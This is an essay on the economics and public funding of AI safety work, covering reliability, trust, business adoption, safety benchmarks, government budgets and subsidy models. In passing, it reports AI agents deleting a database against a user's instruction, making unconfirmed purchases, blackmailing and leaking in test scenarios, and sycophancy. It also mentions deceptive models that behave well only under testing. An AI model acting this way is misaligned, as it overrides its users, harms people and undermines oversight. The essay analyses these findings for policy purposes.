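Training AI models on human ratings makes them both safer and more useful, because people give high marks to answers that refuse to help with a crime and to answers that are clear and useful. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, therefore use this method as their example of a safety technique with "capability externalities", or side benefits for performance. Developers adopted it without a subsidy because it gave them a product they could sell.

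However, answers that people like aren't always reliable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) compared chat models with base models, which haven't had the extra training that turns them into assistants. It found that calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, was 11.5% higher on average in the chat models. It also found that more capable models were more sycophantic, meaning that they more often repeated the answer the user seemed to want. This was true of base models as well, so human feedback can't be the only cause.

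General progress in AI doesn't guarantee reliability either. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as editing files or making purchases. Using standards borrowed from fields like aviation and nuclear power, it checked whether an agent behaved the same way each time, whether it could handle small changes such as a reworded request, whether it could predict when it was likely to fail, and how much damage its failures did.

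Their measure of consistency differs from accuracy. For each task, it is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task scores zero, while one that always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the others scores one, although both are right 50% of the time. The second agent is much easier to use because its owner can learn which jobs to give it.

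Rabanser and colleagues found that over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose a good deal but overall reliability hardly improved. They also point to failures outside the laboratory. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database after its user told it not to, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without asking for confirmation.

These results suggest that research aimed at reliability could achieve something that making models more capable has not. That supports the co-benefit argument, but only for this kind of research. Rabanser and colleagues did not test resistance to deliberate attacks or the alignment of a system's values, so an agent could score well and still help somebody build a weapon.

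### From reliability to trust

Surveys measure how much people trust AI, which can differ from how trustworthy it is. The trust index in *From tools to thieves* (2025), for example, combines how strongly people agree that AI will be accurate, benefit most people and be safe to use. Someone could agree with all of this without ever having checked an AI's answers.

Some businesses trust AI without checking its output. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned a survey of 3,500 businesses in early 2025, and interviewers spoke to 100 of them in more depth. In *AI Adoption Research* (2026), which reports the results, 84% of the businesses using AI said that staff gave its output at least some checking. But a few of those interviewed didn't check ChatGPT's output because they saw no need to, including one large company that used it to save time. A publicity campaign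 could increase trust and use without making AI more trustworthy, and more businesses would then rely on unchecked output.

Good safety research can also lower trust. If researchers show that a popular model will blackmail people in a test, its users have a reason to trust it less. This is useful, since they can then keep it away from sensitive work, but the ministers promised that safety work would increase trust.

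Even when a system becomes more reliable, the public may not notice. Participants in an Australian health survey, *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), thought of safety mainly as regulation and oversight, not just technical quality. They wanted a doctor to review any summary an AI system had written and to know who was responsible for mistakes, neither of which a better training method would provide.

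Independent certification is one way to show that an AI system is reliable. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) proposes that laws set minimum requirements, technical standards spell them out, and outside bodies check whether systems comply. In June, Connecticut's governor signed a law creating a pilot programme for organisations that would do this checking. The paper acknowledges that buyers may not care enough about a certificate for it to change anything, but argues that certificates in other industries became important when market and policy conditions gave them force. For AI, an insurer or a government department could refuse to deal with uncertified systems.

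### From trust to adoption

Many people choose unreliability as a reason for not using AI when interviewers offer it as an option. In YouGov's *Will AI replace traditional software tools for small businesses in the UK*, 65% of small businesses that used software named reliability and accuracy as a top barrier, and 51% named data security and privacy. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. SMEweb's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* reports that 21% of the 1,320 micro and small businesses surveyed in Britain in 2026 used AI regularly, and lists trust as a cause, along with cost and skills.

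Trust looks less important in DSIT's much larger survey. The table gives the share of businesses that named each barrier and, among those, the share that called it significant. Multiplying the two gives roughly the share of businesses that each barrier seriously affected.

| Barrier to adopting AI | Named it | Of those, called it significant | Share of all businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use found for AI | 71% | 62% | 44% |
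| Limited skills or knowledge | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Lack of tools or platforms | 48% | 64% | 31% |
| Unclear regulation | 28% | 72% | 20% |
| Ethical concerns | 22% | 80% | 18% |
| High cost | 23% | 76% | 17% |

DSIT's summary says that ethical concerns were the most significant barrier, but this is true only among businesses that had such concerns. The concerns raised in interviews were mostly about job losses and bias in hiring. Research on controlling advanced AI would do nothing about job losses and probably little about hiring bias.

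The surveys disagree partly because they offered different answers. DSIT's list had no option for unreliable output, so businesses worried about it had to express that another way. YouGov asked about reliability directly, but its respondents already used other software, and 80% of those using traditional software said they were satisfied with it. Satisfied businesses could name unreliability as a fault in AI even if it wasn't what stopped them from buying it.

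Businesses' actions are better evidence than the reasons they gave. Most of those interviewed for DSIT said their worries about trust had not prevented or delayed their use of AI. ONS, Britain's official statistics office, found that among businesses with at least 10 employees, the share using AI rose from about 12% in September 2023 to 35% in June 2026. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' reliability improved little over much of the same period. In the June survey, 41% of businesses reported no barriers to adoption, and the others were more likely to mention expertise or cost than regulation or employees' concerns.

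Distrust didn't stop businesses from trying AI, but it may still limit how much they use it. In the ONS survey, only 10% of businesses using AI described their use as extensive. DSIT found that 85% of adopters used AI for language tasks such as writing text, where staff can read the result before using it. Only 7% used agents, although DSIT thought this was probably because agents were new. Among businesses that used each technology or planned to, 32% reported significant barriers to using agents, compared with 18% for language tools.

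These figures fit a version of the co-benefit argument in which reliability matters most when businesses let AI act without supervision, but they don't prove it because they are self-reported. A better test would give some businesses a more reliable tool, tell others only that their tool had passed a safety test, and measure how much each group used it. This would show whether trust, reliability or both affected use.

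### From adoption to output

Most businesses that use AI think it helps, but few credit it with raising their revenue. Of the 700 adopters DSIT surveyed, 75% said AI had improved their workforce's productivity, while 77% reported no change in revenue and 12% reported an increase. Only 16% of those reporting an increase thought AI was responsible to a great extent, which is about 2% of all adopters.

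These are the businesses' own estimates, and many had no formal way to measure the effect. Revenue is also an incomplete measure, since a business that does the same work in fewer hours benefits even if its sales stay the same. The survey is from early 2025, when the tools were much weaker. Still, the survey doesn't support the idea that getting more businesses to adopt AI quickly leads to growth.

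Unreliability probably reduces the benefit businesses get from AI more than it reduces adoption. Two-thirds of adopters told DSIT that staff put significant input into AI output or did significant checking. If a tool drafts a report in a minute and someone then spends an hour checking it, the business counts as an adopter but has saved very little time. Fewer errors would immediately make the tool more valuable to the business, which is also why the business would pay for a better one.

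### Telling safety from capability

If customers will pay for part of what people call safety work, a government needs to know which part. Ren and colleagues tried to find out by comparing safety benchmarks (standard tests of a model's behaviour) with tests of general capability. They used 26 chat models and 12 capability tests in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.

They first put all the capability results on a common scale and combined them into one score, weighted to separate the models as much as possible. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by this capability score and by each safety benchmark, adjusted so that higher always meant safer, and compared the rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings were identical, zero means they were unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tended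 to be less safe.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives conversational answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists tricks meant to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% |
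| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so TruthfulQA was at least as closely tied to general capability as a typical capability test. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were tied to capability in this way, and that a company could improve its "safety" results just by training a larger model, which they called safetywashing. They also warned that researchers have a reason to describe capability work as safety work when they apply for grants, which is the relabelling problem.

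The correlation between calibration and accuracy depended heavily on how calibration was measured. The Brier score, a common measure, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, because it also improves when a model gets more answers right. Another measure, based only on the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of 20.1%. A funder that paid for improvements in the Brier score would mostly be paying for accuracy.

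A high correlation suggests that a safety property will probably improve as models get better, even without a grant, though the property may still be important. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since a test that measured nothing would also have a low correlation. The models Ren and colleagues used are now old, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest.

Later research supports the general warning but complicates it. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to other tests of the same property, though for privacy and unsafe behaviour the relationship was negative. In contrast, models that did well on tests of refusing harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless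 requests too, which can drive away a developer's customers.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that, among agents, models with more general knowledge were better at completing customer-service tasks (a correlation of +0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44 among 21 models). The second correlation weakened to −0.16 when Wang and colleagues enlarged the group to 40 models. The negative relationship is therefore uncertain, but there is no sign that more knowledgeable models can be relied on to behave better.

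### The co-benefit dilemma

The case for funding safety work because it also makes AI more reliable and trusted is strongest for the work that least needs public money. Companies will pay for safety improvements that customers want, so a subsidy for those either replaces company money or speeds up capability development. A subsidy could make a real difference for improvements that customers don't want, but the government can't promise that these will add much adoption or growth.

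Customers will pay for some safety work, such as reducing factual errors. A law firm, for example, will pay more for a model that doesn't invent court cases. Suppose a developer plans to spend $100 million on reducing errors next year, and a government offers $20 million for the same work. The developer can accept the grant and cut its own spending to $80 million. The model then makes as many errors as it would have without the grant, and the subsidy's additionality, the share of the work that would not have happened without it, is zero. If the developer spends the full $120 million, the model makes fewer errors, but it is also a more capable product, and the profits can pay for training the next one. Funding this work may be good industrial policy, but that isn't a strong reason to take the money from a safety budget.

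Research on deceptive behaviour is different. A deceptive model might behave well during testing and pursue some other aim after release. Customers can't easily tell whether a developer has solved this problem, and if the research works, they notice only that nothing went wrong. Most of the harm would also fall on outsiders, and rivals could copy any method that a developer published. The case for public funding is therefore strong, but the research probably won't raise adoption much within a year.

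The Challenge Fund's announcement promised more adoption and growth, and gave priority to projects that would not happen without the fund's support. That is a sensible rule for spending public money, but the projects that qualify will often be ones that no customer will pay for, and those are the least likely to increase adoption soon.

The division isn't perfectly clean, because customers care about some of this behaviour, such as an agent leaking their files. In the fictional scenarios that Wang and colleagues used, blackmail or leaking made up 85% of Mistral-Large's decisions and 1% of o3-mini's. They also found that models from different developers could have similar general knowledge but very different safety results. This suggests that safety depends partly on what developers choose to do, and that some already do much more than others. Research with no commercial value today could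 become valuable once businesses want agents to work for weeks without supervision, and a government might reasonably fund it before companies do.

### Paying for shared tests

The best reply to the dilemma is that companies can underfund the measurement of reliability even when they compete to sell reliable models. A developer gains from making its own model more reliable. It gains much less from a fair public test that shows buyers which model is best, and it loses if a rival's model comes out ahead. As with the shared testing method in the earlier example, no single developer gains enough to pay for the test.

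Without good shared tests, companies can choose ones that make their models look good. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias test that developers report for new commercial models, although its results are closer to those of reasoning tests than of other bias tests. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

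Other tests have simpler faults. R-Judge asks a model to judge whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. Wang and colleagues calculated that a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models they tested, even though those five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that the field had overlooked decades of established methods for measuring risk.

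Better measurement could be inexpensive. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on a single type of advanced chip, a tiny amount for the companies whose models they tested. The researchers published their data and argued that a shared, standard collection of results would let the field keep checking whether its tests work. A public body could maintain such a collection, which could also support certification of the kind Connecticut is trying.

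Shared tests would still partly face the dilemma, because developers would train their models to do well on a good reliability test, which would make their products more capable and easier to sell. But the government would be paying for information that every buyer and regulator could use, rather than for one company's product. It would have to keep paying, because a test loses its value once models have learned from its questions.

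## What do governments spend on AI safety, and what do they spend on AI capability?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a public body, could maintain shared tests of this kind. It is the best-funded agency in the world for testing advanced models, according to a September 2026 column in Mint, but it gets only about an eighth of the money in Britain's main AI plan. Most of the rest goes to computing power and support for AI companies.

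Other governments' spending is harder to compare because some publish a yearly budget, others publish a total for four or five years, and ministers sometimes announce free services from companies alongside public money.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. In the June 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years, the UK government awarded it £240 million. The two figures, which Mint lists side by side, largely describe the same money and can't be added together. DSIT's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* gives the £240 million as the total up to 2029-30, which is £60 million a year over four years.

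In October 2026 the government promised AISI another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement doesn't split the money by year, but if AISI spent it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget would rise to around £100 million a year.

AISI spends its money on staff, testing, research and grants. It has more than 100 technical staff, including some from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Even at £200,000 each, 100 people would cost £20 million, less than a third of the yearly budget. The rest has to cover policy and operations staff, outside grants and the cost of running experiments. By January 2026 the institute had tested 30 advanced models, according to DSIT's progress report *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). Its researchers study whether models can help with cyberattacks, how well safeguards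 hold up, and whether a model could copy itself or escape control. They also give away some of their testing software, including a tool called Inspect.

AISI can test models before their release only because companies let it. In June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with early access to both Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's models (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A larger budget would not guarantee that access if a company stopped cooperating.

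Britain also funds AI safety work outside the institute's budget. DSIT has an £11 million fund for AI assurance, meaning independent checks on whether systems are safe and work as promised. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs high-risk research, has a programme on mathematical guarantees for AI systems, but pays for it from a general budget that was £220 million a year in 2025. A full total would have to include the safety share of general budgets like ARIA's.

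Reorganisation could also affect how much AISI achieves with its funding. In July 2026 the government was merging AISI's parent department into a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. According to Computer Weekly, the crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko warned that such changes take 12 months, which he called "an eternity in AI", and asked for reassurance that the institute would keep its momentum.

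### Who pays for the Alignment Project?

British taxpayers pay for only part of the Alignment Project, which AISI runs. The fund started in July 2025 with over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Amazon's cloud computing business also offered up to £5 million in computing credits. By February 2026, the fund had grown to over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, the UK government announced when it awarded the first grants. The money went to 60 projects in eight countries. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000.

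The other supporters include Microsoft and Anthropic, the AI safety institutes of Canada and Australia, and several charities and investors. The government published the size of OpenAI's contribution but not of the others. The £27 million is therefore a good measure of how much research the fund can pay for, but not of how much Britain spends.

AISI tests models made by companies that pay into its research fund. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the fund but less than a tenth of AISI's own yearly budget, so the institute could do its testing without it. Grantees are more exposed to losing the companies' money, because some may depend on a later round that would also require it.

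In February the UK government said a second grant round would open in the summer. By August it had closed applications and said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although AISI expected to offer other academic grants. Universities can't easily hire people for research that takes several years on the basis of one grant round. AISI's Challenge Fund is smaller, at £5 million, with grants of up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

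### What Britain spends on capability

The Spending Review allocated just over £2 billion to the government's AI plan for the four years from April 2026. AISI's £240 million is about 12% of that. This is the best ratio available for Britain, because both figures come from the same document, cover the same years and belong to the same plan.

The largest uses of the remaining £1.76 billion or so are a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, a set of public supercomputers, and up to £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies. Another £48 million goes to university courses and scholarships, and some of the rest helps businesses adopt AI. Teaching people to use existing tools isn't strictly capability development, so the 12% is safety's share of an AI plan and shouldn't be read as a ratio of safety to capability spending.

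Adding more programmes makes the comparison less accurate. The government is also spending up to £750 million on a supercomputer in Edinburgh. Including it would lower AISI's share to about 9%, but scientists will also use the machine for weather prediction, drug design and fusion research. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the largest public research funder, has set aside £1.6 billion for AI over the same four years, according to DSIT's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. That sum includes work UKRI does on DSIT's behalf, so the AI plan may already include part of it.

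Identical totals can also refer to different things. The minister who spoke in the Lords in June put investment in "sovereign AI capabilities" at £1.6 billion, made up of £500 million for British companies and £1.1 billion for an AI hardware plan. This is a different total from UKRI's £1.6 billion, and the £500 million is the same money as the Sovereign AI Unit's. In January 2026 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, wrote that the government had committed £2 billion to expanding computing capacity, but in the Spending Review the whole plan, including AISI, came to about £2 billion. Adding up the figures in press releases would count some of this money two or three times.

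Capability spending also pays for some safety work. AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing, which the government bought mainly for researchers and start-ups. If AISI used 5% of it over the machines' lifetime, that share would be worth £75 million, more than a year of the institute's budget, and none of it would appear as safety spending.

Spending on AI capability can also advance safety. In June 2026 the government gave Oxford and University College London up to £60 million to develop new kinds of AI. DSIT's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper* also promotes these as more reliable. David Barber, who leads the London laboratory, said that many current systems still give inaccurate answers. If his laboratory fixes that, it will have done some of what ministers expect from safety research, although its main purpose is to build better models.

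### The October 2026 package

The £120 million for AISI was part of a larger set of announcements around the October Budget. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the industry association techUK, puts the total at more than £700 million and lists at least £415 million of that as AI security. The £40 million unit for rogue agents in the table comes from the Budget document, as quoted in Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), and is not in techUK's list.

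| Item | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | A laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats, plus surveillance and medical countermeasures |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | Testing, research and technical standards |
| Research procurement scheme | £80 million | Buying new products from British AI companies |
| National vulnerability centre | £70 million | AI tools that find weaknesses in important computer systems |
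| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | AI agents for cyber defence, including a £25 million challenge fund |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £60 million | Investment in British AI companies |
| AI Pathfinder Fund | £60 million | Growth and adoption |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Investigating and responding to incidents in which AI agents go rogue |
| Local AI partnerships | £30 million | Adoption by councils, businesses and colleges |
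| AI Economics Institute | £23 million | Research on jobs and growth, over three years |
| Chip design academy | £18 million | Training engineers |
| AI Challenge Prize | £15 million | Rewards for useful AI, starting with health |

Much of the "AI security" money isn't for making AI systems safer. The cyber programmes use AI to protect other computers, and the biosecurity laboratory uses it to look for dangerous diseases. These are mostly what Sandbrink and colleagues call defensive technologies. Only AISI and the unit for rogue agents clearly fit the narrower meaning of safety work.

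The share of the package that counts as safety spending depends heavily on the definition of safety. AISI's £120 million, which is for testing and research on the models themselves, is about 17% of techUK's total, while everything techUK lists under security comes to 59%.

The procurement scheme is also difficult to classify. According to HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026), the government launched it in August with £100 million. The scheme can pay companies in advance and lets them keep the rights to what they invent, so it subsidises British AI firms as well as buying from them. Some of the extra money is for AI security and assurance products, but the Treasury did not say how much. The Treasury also put the increase at £60 million, while techUK put it at £80 million after the Budget.

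OpenAI and Anthropic promised the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. This is more than the government's £165 million for the whole biosecurity programme, but credits are normally valued at what a customer would have paid, and supplying them can cost the companies much less, especially if they have spare capacity. The laboratory also can't use credits to pay a biologist or buy equipment. The credits are best treated as a gift from the companies and left out of public spending totals.

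### The United States

The American equivalent of AISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has a far smaller budget. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. AISI's £66 million is nearly nine times as much, or about $89 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Both bodies test advanced models, but AISI also runs grant programmes, so the gap in funding for testing alone may be smaller.

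Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, told a House committee that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources". He said it was hard to recruit people who could earn much more at a company, and he wanted experts to join for limited "tours of duty". The bill to put CAISI into law would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million.

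CAISI's budget is only part of American spending on AI safety. The National Science Foundation and DARPA, the defence research agency, also fund research on making AI systems robust and secure, but within larger programmes. Dividing CAISI's $10 million by all federal spending on AI research would therefore understate the share that goes to safety.

### Other governments

Canada and Australia contribute to the Alignment Project through their own safety institutes, so the British £27 million already includes some of their safety spending. Adding all three countries' programmes to a world total would count that money twice. The 3 billion euros that Everitt and colleagues reported for the European Union in 2018 doesn't separate safety from capability.

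India shows how far an announced total can be from actual spending. The government approved ₹10,300 crore (a crore is 10 million) for its IndiaAI Mission over five years, according to the Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026). It spent only ₹19 crore in 2024-25. It budgeted ₹2,000 crore for 2025-26, later cutting the estimate to ₹800 crore, and ₹1,000 crore for 2026-27. Spending and the latest budget figures for those three years total about ₹1,820 crore, less than a fifth of the five-year amount. The British figures are also mostly plans, and some are given as "up to" an amount.

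Singapore has committed over S$1 billion to public AI research from 2025 to 2030. The programme is divided into fundamental research, applied research and talent development, according to a parliamentary question to the digital ministry (MDDI, 2026). Safety isn't one of the three categories, though a safety project could qualify under any of them.

| Spending | Amount | Period | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
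| UK, AI Security Institute | £66 million | One year | Safety |
| UK, AI Security Institute | £240 million | Four years to 2029-30 | Safety |
| UK, AI Security Institute, October 2026 addition | £120 million | Not stated | Safety |
| US, CAISI | $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | Safety |
| Alignment Project, all funders | Over £27 million | First grant round | Safety |
| UK, rest of the AI plan | About £1.76 billion | Four years to 2029-30 | Computing, companies, skills and adoption |
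| UK, UKRI research on AI | £1.6 billion | Four years, 2026 to 2030 | Mostly capability and applications |
| India, IndiaAI Mission | ₹1,000 crore | 2026-27 | Mostly capability and adoption |
| Singapore, public AI research | Over S$1 billion | 2025 to 2030 | Research and talent |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, credits for a UK laboratory | Up to £200 million | Not stated | Biosecurity (company gift) |

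Adding the rows together would count some money twice, because the first two overlap, as do parts of the AI plan and UKRI's budget. Some amounts also cover one year and others four, so they can't be compared directly.

### From "safety" to "security" and "standards"

A search of budgets for the word "safety" would now miss the two institutes with the best-known figures. In February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In the statement recorded in the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the new name better reflected what the team had always worked on, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He said its work was not about freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. The institute also gained a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

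The American institute was also called the AI Safety Institute before it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. AISI now coordinates the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of such bodies, according to the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Canada and Australia have kept "safety" in their institutes' names. The Canadian AI Safety Institute has the same initials as the American centre, CAISI.

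British spending shows no shift away from the risk that AI systems might escape human control, although the new names suggest one. Kyle's statement mentioned that risk, and five months later AISI launched the Alignment Project to study it. American funding also stayed at $10 million a year after the name changed. The names could still affect later decisions, because a minister can more easily justify moving money from alignment to cybercrime if the institute's title covers both.

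### How much does the whole world spend?

No government or international body publishes a worldwide total for AI safety spending. The most useful estimate is in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (2025) by Philip Fox, a policy researcher at the KIRA Center in Berlin. Fox estimated that companies, governments, universities and charities together were likely spending at most $400 million a year on alignment, which he defined broadly to include research on controlling AI systems and making them harder to trick.

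Fox started with Stephen McAleese's estimate that charities, companies and universities spent at most $176 million a year on reducing risks from advanced AI. He added $100 million for the world's safety institutes and a generous margin of error of $124 million, nearly a third of the resulting $400 million total. Fox called the calculation very optimistic, meaning that he expected the true amount to be lower. The $400 million was about 0.3% of the $131.5 billion that venture capitalists put into AI start-ups in 2024.

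Newer figures suggest that the $400 million ceiling is now too low. AISI and CAISI together receive about $99 million a year, almost all of the $100 million Fox allowed for all institutes worldwide. Adding roughly $250 million for Anthropic's safety computing brings the total to about $350 million, leaving only $50 million for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the other institutes, and every university and charity in the field. Anthropic may count some work as safety that McAleese would have left out, but spending would still have to be very concentrated in these three organizations for the world total to be under $400 million.

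Fox proposed a Global Alignment Fund to raise the total. He considered 11 countries that had set up or promised safety institutes, with a combined GDP of around $60 trillion. If they spend about 3% of GDP on research and development, and governments fund a fifth of that, public research spending is $360 billion. Contributing 1% of that to the fund would raise $3.6 billion a year, about nine times his ceiling. This is around a tenth of what Jones's rough formula, once corrected, would justify for the United States alone.

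Britain's share of such a fund would be fairly modest. The government plans to spend £20.7 billion on research and development in 2026-27, so 1% would be £207 million. That is about three times AISI's present budget, or twice what it might have each year once the October money arrives.

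## In theory, do subsidies or penalties make AI development safer?

A fund like the one Fox proposed would raise spending on safety, but companies might react in ways that undo some of the benefit. A developer that gets cheaper safety research could spend the savings on a more powerful model. Penalties can also slow useful work or drive companies out of a market. Economists and game theorists have built models of these reactions. The models help identify which facts a policy's effects depend on, though they can't forecast what a particular policy would do.

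### One business and ordinary accidents

The simplest case is a business that uses AI and pays for its mistakes, such as a travel agency whose chatbot gives customers bad legal advice. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. Each business can reduce accidents by collecting more data for safety training. The amount of data it wants is proportional to

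(b / λ)^(1/(1 + β))

where b is how heavily accidents weigh on the business's costs, λ is the price of data, and β is how quickly accidents fall as the data grows.

Only the ratio of b to λ matters. Doubling the cost of accidents through fines therefore has the same effect on safety as halving the price of data through a subsidy. Suppose that β is 1 and that a business spends $1 million on data and loses $1 million to accidents. Either policy leads it to use 41% more data, which cuts accidents by 29%. With the fines, its total bill rises from $2 million to $2.83 million, and the government collects about $0.71 million. With the subsidy, its bill falls to $1.41 million, and the government pays about $0.71 million. (This ignores any change in the fee the business pays the developer.)

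In this case, the choice between subsidies and penalties determines who pays for safety. Tsoy concludes that audits and fines raise safety but cut profits, which might slow adoption, while subsidies raise both safety and profits but cost public money. A subsidy also has to reach whoever does the safety work. A developer's safety training helps every business that uses its model, but the developer recovers only part of that benefit in fees, so it may do too little. Tsoy suggests that a government could subsidise the developer and recover some of the cost by taxing the industry.

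Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks. The model also has only one developer, so nobody is racing to build the most capable system.

### Cheaper computing in a race

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model the race directly. Each developer buys computing power and splits it between performance and safety. Someone outside the race can change the price. This could be a government, or a cloud company that gives a partner a discount. Two formulas describe what the computing produces:

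p = B × Xp^β

s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ)

Xp and Xs are the computing power a developer spends on performance and safety, and p is the resulting performance. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of everyone's total performance. The odds that it avoids causing a disaster are s, so if s is 9, it has a 90% chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how fast safety and performance grow with computing power.

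The most important number is θ, which measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. If a developer doubles performance without spending more on safety, the odds of safety fall by a factor of 2^θ, which is four if θ is 2. A negative θ would mean better performance makes safety easier. Jensen and colleagues mention self-driving cars as a product people are unlikely to buy unless it is both safe and good.

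A computing subsidy lets developers afford more safety work, but it also lets them build more capable systems that need more safety work. Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, more expensive computing raises safety only if θ is greater than α/β. If θ is smaller, cheaper computing raises safety.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the dividing line is at θ = 1, and a developer quadruples both kinds of computing. Performance doubles, and the extra safety computing would by itself double the odds of safety. But the higher performance divides those odds by 2^θ, so the odds change overall by a factor of 4^(0.5 − 0.5θ).

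| Value of θ | Effect on the odds of safety | A system that was 90% safe becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Halves them | 82% safe |
| 1 | None | 90% safe |
| 0.5 | Raises them by 41% | 93% safe |

This calculation shows returns to scale, the effect of a developer increasing both inputs by the same proportion. It doesn't show the new equilibrium, where no developer would gain by changing its plans. After a real price change, developers would also adjust the split between safety and performance in response to one another. Jensen and colleagues used a computer to find those equilibria, and tested their claims on many combinations of numbers rather than proving them.

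Nobody has measured θ for advanced AI, and it probably differs between dangers. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models were better at avoiding common misconceptions but also contained more knowledge that would help someone make biological weapons. Cheap computing could therefore reduce everyday errors while making misuse more dangerous. A government that gives developers general computing subsidies is betting that θ is low for the harms it cares about most.

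### Helping the careful company

A government could instead subsidise only the company that takes safety most seriously. In the model, this often backfires. A modest subsidy encourages the favoured company to spend more on performance, which makes its system harder to secure if θ is high enough. Its rival, now further behind, has a reason to skimp on safety to catch up.

A very large subsidy works differently because once the favoured company's computing is almost free, its rival has practically no chance of winning. The company can then use some of its computing for safety, since it no longer needs all of it for performance. As the price of the company's computing approaches zero, the chance of avoiding disaster approaches 100%.

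But that result depends on the prize having a fixed size. If a better system is worth more, the company has a reason to keep improving it even without a serious rival, and Jensen and colleagues say their claim is then not strictly true. The policy would also give one company control of the field, a drawback the model doesn't include.

The effect of a subsidy also depends on which company counts as "careful". In one version, both companies are equally good at safety, but one wrongly thinks safety is easy. If that company's mistake is large enough and only the winner can cause a disaster, a subsidy does more good when it goes to the company that thinks safety is hard. This is not reliably true if the loser can also cause a disaster.

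In another version, the careful company is the one that would suffer more from a disaster. Jensen's blog post *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors* finds that if one of two otherwise identical companies has to pay more for computing, it is usually safer to charge the careful one. When costs rise, a careless company spends less on safety, while a careful one protects its safety work and gives up performance instead.

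Jensen is tentative about this explanation and suspects that the result depends on assumptions in the model. One assumption is that a company always competes a little, even when far behind, and can still cause a disaster. In an older model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, only the leader can cause a disaster, so a company with no hope of leading drops out and becomes harmless. Whether it is wise to back a careful company therefore depends partly on whether its rivals would give up or take more risks.

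### Paying for results

These problems arise because the subsidy lets a company do whatever it likes with the computing. In later work with Trager and Emery-Xu, which Jensen summarises in *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, the three compared more targeted policies:

- a subsidy that a company can use only for safety research
- a subsidy on all the company's spending, if an auditor certifies that its plans reach a set level of safety
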